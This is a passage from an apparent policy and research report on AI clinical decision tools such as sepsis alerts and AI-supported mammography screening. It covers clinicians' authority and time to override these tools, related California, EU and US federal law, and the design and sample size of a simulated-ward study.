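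Cleveland Clinic (2025) had installed the system in 13 hospitals by September 2025. In a pilot at one of them, it produced a tenth as many false alerts as the older rule-based tools and identified 46% more cases. The announcement gives no mortality figures for the pilot. Cleveland Clinic has also invested in Bayesian Health.

Research on other sepsis alerts is encouraging but doesn't settle whether TREWS saves lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. Hospitals often introduce staff training and new treatment rules along with an alert, so the software may account for only part of the reduction. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand of a different machine-learning alert. With the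 alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. The trial is stronger evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show what TREWS would do in another hospital.

### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to reading supported by the AI product Transpara, which scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that, in the AI-supported group, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the software's findings as they read.

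In MASAI, the new procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%. Standard practice requires 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women, so the tool saved about 880. This took away a large part of the job, whereas AI Consult and TREWS gave staff something extra to answer.

Having only one radiologist read an examination also removed a safeguard, because a second radiologist can catch a cancer that the first one misses. If the only radiologist trusted a wrong "all clear" from the software, no colleague would look at the examination again. The best test of this danger is the number of *interval cancers*, which appear between one screening and the next and include some that the radiologists missed.

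*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, gives the later results. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, which could be due to chance. The trial was meant to show that this rate was not unacceptably higher.

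Radiologists did far fewer readings and found more cancers, and there was no sign that they missed more. This is the strongest result of the three cases. According to the position paper, the extra cancers were mostly small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. But some small cancers would never have harmed the patient, and a clearer fall in interval cancers would have been more convincing than a rise in detection.

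### What was randomised

| | AI Consult | TREWS | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | A red alert at the first check in 35–45% of visits | An alert in about 7% of encounters | A score for every examination |
| Effect on work | About 3.4 extra minutes per visit in the rollout, almost none in the later trial | An extra evaluation to enter for each alert | 44% fewer readings |
| Who set the threshold | Penda's own team, after testing with officers | The developers, after comments from clinicians | The trial's reading rule, applied to the company's scores |
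| How staff could disagree | Acknowledge the red alert and keep the decision | Dismiss the alert | Reach their own conclusion from the images |
| Outside support | OpenAI funded the first study and gave Penda computing credits and advice; the Gates Foundation funded the trial | Johns Hopkins researchers, later Bayesian Health | A commercial AI product within a public screening programme |
| What researchers randomised | Access to the tool, combined with coaching in the first study | Nothing | The whole reading procedure |

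None of these studies randomised coaching, feedback or a reduction in alerts separately. Penda's experience gives good reason to think the three together can make staff act on more alerts. TREWS had a high response rate after its developers changed the alerts, but there was no comparison group without those changes. MASAI directly tested a reduction in work, but combined it with the software's advice to radiologists.

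Penda and MASAI also differed in how a threshold could change. Penda's clinical team could rewrite an instruction when officers complained about it. In MASAI, a fixed score determined whether there was a second reader, but a software update can change what that score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers.

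*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another way of handling disagreement, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had been concerned. This keeps the software from influencing the radiologists' first impressions, but both still have to read every examination.

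### Would other services get the same results?

A clinic that installed AI Consult without Penda's coaching would probably get results closer to those of the first month, when officers resolved few of the red alerts. Penda already had electronic records, regular audits and a team that could fix the software while staff were using it. An earlier rule-based system, together with other quality work, had raised Penda's adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Agweyu and colleagues point out that this high standard may have left less room for improvement, so a weaker clinic could gain more from the same advice. But it would also have more trouble persuading busy staff to use that advice.

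The software is only part of the cost of copying Penda. The language model cost about $0.04 per patient in the trial, and spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool. These figures leave out the engineers, the coaches and any extra time officers spend on each visit. HospiMedica reports that FDA clearance may allow US hospitals using TREWS to receive additional Medicare payments. Those payments would help with the cost of the product, but a hospital would still need enough nurses and doctors to respond to the flags.

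The MASAI result should transfer more easily to other programmes with double reading, because the procedure itself reduces the reading workload, without anyone having to persuade staff to do more. Germany also requires two independent readers, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists. The European position paper cites non-randomised studies of AI-supported screening in which detection rose by 17–18%, a smaller rise than in MASAI but still substantial. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, there is no second reading to remove.

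Even with double reading, a manager shouldn't cut radiologists' hours by 44%. MASAI removed the second reading of examinations that the software had scored from 1 to 9, so the remaining readings include a larger share of suspicious images, which are likely to take longer.

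## Can the law give staff the authority to disagree?

A law can intervene in four ways. It can require a person, not software, to make the decision. It can require employers to keep that person free to override the tool, and it can protect her job if she does. It can also determine who is liable when she follows wrong advice and a patient is harmed.

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Assembly Bill (AB) 1979, which requires hospitals and clinics to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. The same day, he vetoed AB 2575, which would have banned retaliation against workers for overriding a tool and stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability on the grounds that a worker hadn't overridden it.

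### Requiring a human to decide

A 2024 California law prohibits state-regulated health plans and insurers from letting software decide whether care is medically necessary. According to BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024), a doctor or another licensed professional must make that decision. But a reviewer who approved every software recommendation without reading the file could appear to comply. NaviHealth already had physicians make the final decision, so a rule like this would have changed little there.

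In September 2026, Newsom also vetoed a stricter rule of this kind for psychotherapy, Senate Bill (SB) 903. The bill would have required licensed professionals to review and approve diagnoses, treatment plans and triage decisions produced by AI, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary of the California bills by the law firm Holland & Knight. Newsom objected that the bill was broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools. Compulsory review also takes time. If a clinic screened 200 patients a week and each approval took three minutes, the approvals would take ten hours of a professional's week. A professional without that time would probably approve results without reading them.

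European courts can treat a score as an automated decision even when a person gives the final approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had indicated that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

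The Court wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank, which didn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA knew, but could have replied that it hadn't made a decision.

This ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a clerk who always agrees. However, it doesn't distinguish a clerk with no authority to disagree from one who checks carefully and agrees because the tool is accurate, since both draw strongly on the score. The case also involved two organisations, so it is less clear how the reasoning applies to a hospital or agency that runs its own tool.

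The ruling protects the person the tool scores and helps staff only indirectly. A bank might give its loan officers more discretion so that the score no longer determines the result. But it could also keep the automated decision under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as explicit consent, and let applicants ask for human review. The reviewing officer would still need enough time and authority to change the result.

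### Requiring that staff be able to override

AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), covers AI systems that produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output to help with the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. When clinicians use such output, the hospital, clinic or practice must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Health facilities must not use AI to perform clinical functions that legally require a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff to perform them.

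The enacted duty covers only a professional's *ability* to exercise independent judgement, so a hospital could comply even if its nurses never disagreed with a tool. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that legislators chose this wording deliberately, replacing "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise". Holland & Knight overstate the duty when they describe the law as requiring reasonable steps to ensure that a professional *exercises* independent judgement.

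Legislators weakened the bill in other ways too. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) notes that they deleted a requirement to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a tool's output. The July draft still applied the state's enforcement rules for licensed hospitals and clinics to violations, but the enacted version dropped that provision. The enacted law gives the medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who violate it and allows licensing boards to seek a court order against unlicensed practice. It also preserves regulators' other existing powers.

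So the main duty falls on institutions, while the enforcement provisions concern physicians and unlicensed practice. The law gives no new complaint procedure to a nurse whose manager tells her to obey every alert. The California Hospital Association had opposed the July draft unless legislators amended it. Its *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists the final law as "Passed Neutral as Amended", which suggests that hospitals did not expect it to restrict them much.

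The EU's AI Act divides the work between the company that supplies a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
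- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. This addresses effective authority more directly than AB 1979 does. An employer that formally allowed overrides but dismissed everyone who made them would have trouble arguing that its staff had the necessary authority.

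Article 14's reference to automation bias is less helpful. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the law focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a nurse who knows about automation bias may still have no time to check an alert.

Neither article's duties apply to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them:

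| Date | High-risk systems covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the act | Tools for assessing entitlement to public benefits, sorting emergency calls or choosing job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that EU product-safety laws cover and that need an outside assessment | Many medical devices that use AI |

A benefits office may therefore have to comply eight months before a hospital ward using an AI medical device. The high-risk rules may not cover some older tools until later, because the act generally exempts systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly.

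### Protecting staff who override

AB 2575 would have prohibited an employer from punishing a worker "based solely on" her decision to override or rely on a clinical tool. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), covered workers who provide direct patient care and use their professional judgement within their scope of practice. They could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, and the commissioner could have ordered temporary relief, issued a citation or sued the employer.

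The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Its president, Sandy Reding, argues in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients, and that employers want machines to overrule nurses. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Liz Ortega, who argues that workers face blame from both directions, because employers press them to defer to unreliable systems and they then risk legal and professional blame when the advice fails. This is why the bill protected reliance on a tool as well as overrides.

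A coalition of hospitals, doctors, health plans and other businesses opposed the bill. In its letter of 18 August, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), the coalition warned that workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override the tools without review, and that hospitals would become liable if they tried to correct a clinician's mistake. It also objected to the cost of disclosing information about each tool, especially for hospitals serving poorer patients.

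Hospitals need to review overrides because some are wrong and can harm patients, but "unrestrained" was an exaggeration. Even the June draft, in LegiScan's *AB 2575* (2026), preserved workers' duty to meet the standard of care. The final version also preserved their duty to follow written procedures and let an employer present evidence that it had punished a worker for another reason, such as poor care. Legislators dropped the disclosure requirements before the bill reached the governor.

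The word "solely" would have made the protection weak. If a nurse overrides an alert and also finishes her notes an hour late, and the hospital gives both as reasons for suspending her, she would struggle to prove that the override was the only reason, even if it was the main one.

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought the "solely based on" standard was impractical and the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards.

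The final text already partly addressed the second objection. It required the commissioner to decide whether retaliation had occurred, but not to make a final ruling on whether the worker had met her clinical duties. Still, if a hospital claimed it dismissed a nurse for missing obvious signs of sepsis, the commissioner would struggle to judge that explanation without some view of her care. The commissioner could also have looked at evidence that needs less medical knowledge, such as whether the hospital had dismissed other nurses who made similar mistakes when not using a tool.

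Disputes over protocols would have been harder to settle. The bill preserved workers' duty to follow written procedures, except procedures that required them to accept a tool's output. A hospital might call "give fluids to every patient with a sepsis alert" a treatment procedure, while a nurse might call it an order to obey the software. The commissioner would have had to decide between them.

Newsom did sign SB 947, which gives employees some protection against monitoring from July 2027. According to Holland & Knight, an employer will not be able to discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a human must support the decision with other evidence. A hospital couldn't dismiss a nurse just because software had rated her compliance as poor, but a manager could still cite her overrides after reading the patients' records.

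### The federal Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a more ambitious bill on 9 October 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would apply to employers of health professionals nationwide. It would also cover people who decide whether an insurer pays for care, so it could protect staff like naviHealth's reviewers.

Each employer would need a policy allowing professionals to override a tool "in a timely manner" when they judged this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The employer would have to train them in how the tool works, its limits and possible biases, and when and how to override it. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union, would advise on the policy and meet at least every three months. Management would have to review the committee's findings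 but would not have to accept them.

The bill prohibits punishing someone for overriding a tool in line with these rules. Punishment includes dismissal, a bad review, a lost promotion and a more burdensome work schedule.

The burden of proof would also favour staff more than it does under AB 2575. For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the standard from an aviation whistleblower law. A worker must show that her protected action *contributed* to the punishment. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. The nurse with the late notes would have a much better chance under this test.

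The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or up to $769,870 for repeat violations. Workers could also sue for lost pay and other damages, and ask the court to reinstate them temporarily during the case. If an employer punished an override, the court could award between $5,000 and $20,000 in statutory damages for each violation. Workers could sue even if they had agreed in advance to settle disputes by arbitration. None of this would protect a clinician from a malpractice claim if her override harmed a patient.

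The limits on override data are harder to judge. An employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing data on how often a particular professional, or a small identifiable group, departs from a tool's output, with exceptions for informing patients and for legal cases. The prohibition would make it harder to use override rates as a performance target, as naviHealth did, but it might prevent useful feedback, such as Penda's ranking of its officers. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a supervisor could look up one nurse's overrides to coach her. Employers could still study the tool's own performance.

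The bill went to the Senate's health committee on the day it was introduced, and it has not become law. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Who pays when nobody overrides?

AB 2575 also dealt with the liability of companies and hospitals. A *superseding cause* is a later event that breaks the legal connection between a defendant's mistake and an injury. Suppose a tool recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse gives it, and it harms the patient. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the tool was a superseding cause. If the court agreed, the developer would owe nothing.

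AB 2575 would have denied that defence to anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool, except licensed clinicians facing malpractice claims over direct patient care. A developer could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame, or presented evidence that it had clearly warned the hospital. If a jury had put 30% of the fault on the developer, the developer might have owed about $300,000 in this simplified example.

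The union presented the clause as a way to stop companies from scapegoating workers. That is partly right, but a worker could still have been partly blamed. The clause would probably have mattered most to developers, because a hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the nurses it employs and so gains less by blaming them than a developer would.

A developer that expects to pay for some of the harm has more reason to reduce errors or to warn hospitals that a tool needs careful checking. It may also raise its prices or withdraw a useful product. The hospital coalition warned that the bill's liability rules would force providers to reconsider using such tools.

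Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that Newsom doesn't discuss this clause in his veto message. We therefore can't infer from his comments about the Labor Commissioner that he opposed it. An existing California law prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but after the veto they can still argue that a human should have stopped it.

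### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on an untested assumption that people can supervise algorithms effectively. If people can't, Green argues, an agency can still use the promise of human oversight to justify adopting a faulty or controversial tool. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

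Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the tool.

Green can be right even though people sometimes catch errors. Allegheny's screeners often responded sensibly to faulty scores, and about a tenth of the bail judges did better than their algorithm. But the other judges would have been a poor safeguard, and a law that simply required a judge to decide would have treated them the same as the judges who did better.

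In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux accepts that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions designed on the assumption that they will fail. He distinguishes people who take part in making a decision from those who correct it afterwards, because they need different kinds of support. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions and holding them accountable. This could make oversight more reliable, provided staff have to justify accepting a recommendation as well as overriding one.

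Green's criticism applies strongly to AB 1979. A hospital could write a policy on independent judgement, hold a short training session and describe its tool as supervised, without measuring whether anyone catches the tool's errors. The criticism is weaker against the AI Act, which also requires suppliers to manage risks and meet accuracy standards, so human oversight isn't the only safeguard. But Article 26 doesn't explicitly require an employer to show that staff can catch errors under their normal workload.

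The liability clause in AB 2575 would have addressed part of Green's concern, because it didn't depend on human oversight working. Even if nobody could realistically have caught the error, the developer would have had one fewer way to avoid responsibility.

Green's alternative also has drawbacks. It would delay useful tools, and a public vote suits a welfare agency better than a private clinic. If the evidence requirement were weak, an agency could meet it with a laboratory experiment in which staff had plenty of time and nothing to lose.

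### Permission without time

A right to override can help only with errors that staff have time to find. Suppose a nurse has time to check 65% of her alerts, notices 60% of the errors in those she checks, and is too afraid of punishment to act on half of the errors she notices. Out of 100 wrong alerts, she would reject about 20 (0.65 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 100).

Removing the fear would raise that to 39. Giving her time to check everything without removing the fear would raise it to 30. If the hospital did both, she would reject 60. These numbers are invented, but they show why a law against retaliation could help a great deal and still leave many errors uncorrected.

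None of the laws and bills above sets a minimum time for checking recommendations or a maximum number of alerts per worker:

| Rule | Status | What could help staff get more time |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | In force from January 2027 | A regulator or court might decide that "reasonable steps" include adequate staffing |
| AB 2575 | Vetoed | Nothing |
| Right to Override Act | Not enacted | Timely overrides, and a committee that could recommend changes |
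| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | "Necessary support", which could include time |

The AI Act's requirement for support is the most useful of these. But Article 26 also lets an organisation decide how to arrange its own resources when it carries out the supplier's oversight measures. An employer could cite that freedom if staff argued that support meant fewer cases per person. A supplier could help by stating in its instructions how long a proper check takes, since the organisation must follow those instructions.

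Unions can also negotiate terms on AI and staffing. Nurses in New York won a three-year contract with safeguards against AI after a 41-day strike that began in January 2026. Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx later laid off 12 nurses who reviewed patients' records and made the case to insurers for covering the patients' care. The union says software replaced them, in breach of the contract. Montefiore calls the claims inaccurate and describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork.

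Thubron doesn't quote the contract's terms on AI or staffing, so we can't judge from the article who is right or whether the contract gives the remaining nurses time to check a tool. The dispute does show why job protection matters to the authority to disagree. Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses, said the work involved complex discussions about medication and discharge. If a hospital removes the people who have those discussions, it loses their judgement even if the remaining staff have a right to override the tool.

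California regulations already deal with time more directly, though legislators didn't write them with AI in mind. They let a hospital assign each nurse at most five patients on an ordinary medical or surgical ward, which is as many as the nurse in the earlier workload example could manage. But they don't limit alerts, so a hospital could double the number per patient without having to add a nurse.

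## How can an evaluation take workload and authority into account?

To learn whether staff can correct a tool on an ordinary shift, researchers have to test the staff and the tool together, with a normal number of cases and the workplace's rules for disagreeing with the tool. A method called joint activity testing evaluates staff and tool together. Researchers could add the normal caseload and the workplace rules in a simulation, then check the results in a live service.

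### Testing people and a tool together

Engineers at Ohio State University developed joint activity testing for work in which mistakes can be fatal, such as nursing and aviation. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. The test includes cases where the tool does well, is mediocre or is badly wrong. The researchers then plot joint performance against difficulty, which can reveal where performance would collapse, according to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*.

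The team published a large test of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. They used four displays: one without AI, one with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, one with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and one with both. Every display showed vital signs and laboratory results, and participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

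Participants performed 53–67% better than they did without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations highlighting data had similar but smaller effects on their own, and adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even though the highlighted data sometimes contradicted the prediction. This suggests that explanations may not protect staff from bad advice. Rayo thinks the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

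These percentages measure how well participants' concern matched the patients' condition, with higher concern for emergencies and lower concern for other patients counting as better performance. A fall of 100% therefore doesn't mean that every answer was wrong. Suppose performance were the average rating for emergencies minus the average for other patients, and participants without AI gave averages of 7 and 3, a gap of 4 points. A fall of 100% would mean that participants were equally worried about both groups, and a fall of 120% would mean that they rated emergencies 0.8 points lower than other patients. Morey and colleagues may have used a more complicated measure, but they do report that misleading predictions led participants to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

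We can't convert the percentages into a catch rate, because a concern rating of 6 doesn't show whether the nurse would have called a doctor. But they show why an average can mislead. Suppose a tool improved performance by 60% in nine cases out of ten and worsened it by 108% in the tenth. The simple average would be a gain of about 43%, and a hospital that saw only that figure might never look at the tenth case.

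The study gives strong evidence that misleading predictions can make people worse at cases they would otherwise find easy. Its evidence about experienced nurses is weaker, because only 12 took part and most of the students were undergraduates. The study also didn't vary workload or authority. No participant had to look after eight patients instead of five, or get a supervisor's approval for a rating that contradicted the prediction. The drop in performance therefore can't be attributed to either pressure, and we don't know how much larger it would have been under those conditions.

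Morey and colleagues don't compare their results with what happened after any hospital adopted the tool, so they go too far in calling testing people and AI together "the only reliable method for predicting real-world impacts". They are more convincing when they say the method needs careful planning and expertise, and is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. They are developing software and a guide to make this kind of testing easier.

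### What earlier studies measured

A study of workload and authority also needs the right measures. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman and colleagues argue that researchers depend too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the tool's own task. Besides their point about people who follow only part of a recommendation, they identify three problems:

- A study may present the tool as a second opinion when a hospital would use it as a bedside alert.
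- The tool's task may be only one part of the person's job.
- People may find uses that the designers didn't expect, such as showing an explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

Testing only one part of the job is a particular problem for research on workload, because a study that removes everything from a nurse's job except the question the tool answers also removes most of what makes her busy. Sivaraman and colleagues propose having radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words, as they do for real patients, instead of asking them only whether they agree with the software. They also warn that a result for a tool in one role, such as an assistant, may not hold for a tool in another, such as an alarm.

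Even with these changes, a study needs to record which staff rejected which recommendations. A hospital can't find out whether requiring a written reason suppresses good objections unless it counts the objections. The sensible response to the critique is to keep this record and add measures of what staff did next and what happened to the patient.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, show that medical researchers have done little of this. They reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Twenty-six were surveys, 17 took place in simulated laboratories and only two took place in real clinical settings. Twelve of the 45 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Only three recruited nurses, although nurses answer many hospital alerts.

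Thirteen of the studies analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, but only two measured how often people agreed with the tool when it was wrong. One study imposed time limits, which reduced participants' diagnostic accuracy when they worked without AI. With AI, participants under a time limit did as well as people who had no limit. That fits the earlier finding that a rushed expert can benefit from relying on a tool, but it gives little evidence of what happens when the tool is wrong.

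None of the factors that Jackson and colleagues discuss concerns permission to override. They looked mainly for characteristics of clinicians and technology and left out smaller studies, so they may have missed research on it. But the 45 studies they included mostly measure how experts and beginners respond to advice, so a hospital can't use them to predict what will happen if it requires a manager's signature to override.

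Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers measure how clinicians and the AI perform separately and together. They also want studies to record attitudes and decisions, follow people over time and test the effect of feedback. The design below follows most of this advice and adds workload and authority to override, which it leaves out.

### A simulated ward

A simulation can put staff under pressure without endangering patients. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes a British project in which experienced clinicians held mock consultations with actors and made decisions such as whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin. Each clinician took part in three consultations, using three of six decision-support designs selected at random. The "AI" was a convincing imitation, which let the researchers control its recommendations. Other clinicians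 later read the transcripts and judged whether the decisions were appropriate.

A similar study of workload and authority could use a simulated ward. The researchers would start with past cases whose right answers they know, and use a real tool's recommendations so that its mistakes are realistic. One recommendation in ten would be wrong. The mistakes would include false alarms and missed emergencies, some obvious and some plausible, as in joint activity testing.

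The tool should be wrong about as often in the study as it is in real use. If half the recommendations were wrong, the study would need only a fifth as many cases, but participants would soon learn to distrust the tool and would check it more carefully than staff normally do. The share of patients who are really deteriorating should also be realistic, or participants will see an unrealistic mix of true and false alerts.

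The researchers would then randomly assign each nurse five or eight patients. She would also have medicines to give, phone calls to answer and patients to help for reasons unrelated to the tool. Without these tasks, a nurse with eight patients could spend all her time on the alerts.

They would also randomly assign one of three rules for overriding:

- She can reject a recommendation with one click.
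- She must write a reason.
- She must phone a supervisor for approval.

Accepting the tool's recommendation would take one click under all three rules. An actor playing the supervisor would answer after the same delay, ask the same questions and always approve. The call would take time and perhaps embarrass the nurse, but it would never change the nurse's decision. A later study could test what happens when supervisors sometimes refuse.

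Two caseloads and three rules make six groups. The researchers should add two groups without the tool, one for each caseload. Even if the catch rate fell from 60% to 40% on the busy ward, the tool might still be worth having, because busy nurses without it might do worse.

Every group that has the tool must see recommendations with the same wording and appearance. Jackson and colleagues mention a study in which people agreed more often with advice worded as an instruction than with a neutral description. If the supervisor group also saw more forceful wording, nobody could tell which difference had reduced overrides.

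To separate noticing an error from acting on it, the researchers could ask for the nurse's private opinion in a small random sample of cases. She would write down what she thought was wrong with the patient, knowing that the supervisor wouldn't see it, and then enter her official decision. If nurses privately disagreed with 60% of wrong recommendations under every rule but rejected only 30% when they needed approval, the approval requirement would be preventing them from acting on half of their correct objections. Asking for a private opinion in every case would add enough work to change the workload being tested, and might make the nurses think harder than usual.

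| Measure | What the researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Catch rate and wrong-override rate | Whether the nurse rejects each recommendation, with false alarms and missed emergencies counted separately |
| Time per case | Minutes from opening the case to the final decision, including forms and phone calls |
| Neglected work | Late medicines, unanswered calls and patients she didn't see in time |
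| Final outcome | Whether the patient received the right care in time, with more serious mistakes counting for more |

An evaluation can easily leave out the work that people neglect in order to use the tool, but counting that work can reverse the result. In the earlier example, a nurse with eight patients needed 38.4 minutes an hour to check every alert and had only 25 minutes free. If she checked them all anyway, her catch rate would stay at 60% and workload would appear to have no effect. But she would take 13.4 minutes an hour from her other duties.

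*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) recommends separate measurements of time, mental effort, software alerts, alarms from bedside monitors and work on data quality. That would help here, because a nurse with eight patients also has more monitor alarms to answer. If a nurse missed a wrong recommendation while silencing a monitor, a better prediction tool might not have helped her.

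Researchers could test the software and data collection with simulated users before recruiting anyone. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) built a system in which programmed "synthetic psychologists" accept, change or defer an AI diagnosis. They ran 480,000 simulations based on 276 interviews and report that a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. That result is partly built into the program, which has a rule that turns some overrides into acceptances when overriding is harder, so it doesn't show how real psychologists would respond. Such a system is useful for finding broken buttons and missing records, but not for estimating how often real users would catch the AI's errors.

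### How many cases are needed?

The number of *wrong* recommendations determines how precisely a study can measure the catch rate. Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall from 60% to 40%. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it is real (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false positive if it isn't. If p and q are the two catch rates and m is their average, a standard formula gives the number of wrong recommendations in each group:

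[1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the researchers need about 97 wrong recommendations per group. But this assumes that every decision is independent, and a careful nurse will tend to catch more errors than a careless one. If each nurse sees ten wrong recommendations and her answers have a correlation of 0.1, the researchers must multiply 97 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, which gives about 185 wrong recommendations per group. Since only one recommendation in ten is wrong, they need about 1,850 cases per group.

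| Fall in the catch rate | Wrong recommendations per group if all decisions are independent | Wrong recommendations per group if each nurse sees ten | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | about 42 | about 80 | about 800 |
| 60% to 40% | about 97 | about 185 | about 1,850 |
| 60% to 50% | about 390 | about 740 | about 7,400 |

Each nurse would have to work through 100 cases to see ten wrong recommendations, which would take ten hours at six minutes a case. Each group would need 19 nurses, or 1,900 cases in total. The researchers could instead give each nurse 20 cases, two of them with wrong recommendations. Each group would then need only about 1,070 cases, because answers from different nurses are more independent than answers from the same nurse, but it would need 54 nurses. The 20 cases would also take only two hours, which is too short to show what happens when nurses are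 tired or have learned to trust the tool.

If researchers only want to know whether a heavier caseload lowers the overall catch rate, they can combine the results from the three override rules and need about 62 wrong recommendations in each of the six groups. But a hospital may want to know whether the approval rule makes a heavy caseload more harmful. For example, the catch rate might fall from 60% to 40% when overriding is unrestricted, and from 60% to 20% when it requires approval. The study would need about 330 wrong recommendations in each of the four groups involved to detect that 20-point difference between the two falls.

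A study designed around the catch rate could still miss serious harm from wrong overrides. In 1,850 cases, about 1,665 recommendations would be correct, and each nurse would see 90 correct ones. With the same correlation of 0.1, the nurses' decisions on these would provide only as much information as about 168 independent decisions. The study could then reliably detect a rise in the wrong-override rate from 2% to 9%, but not a smaller rise. If the tool is right 90% of the time, that rise would lower final accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, while the fall in the catch rate that the study was designed to detect would lower it by only two.

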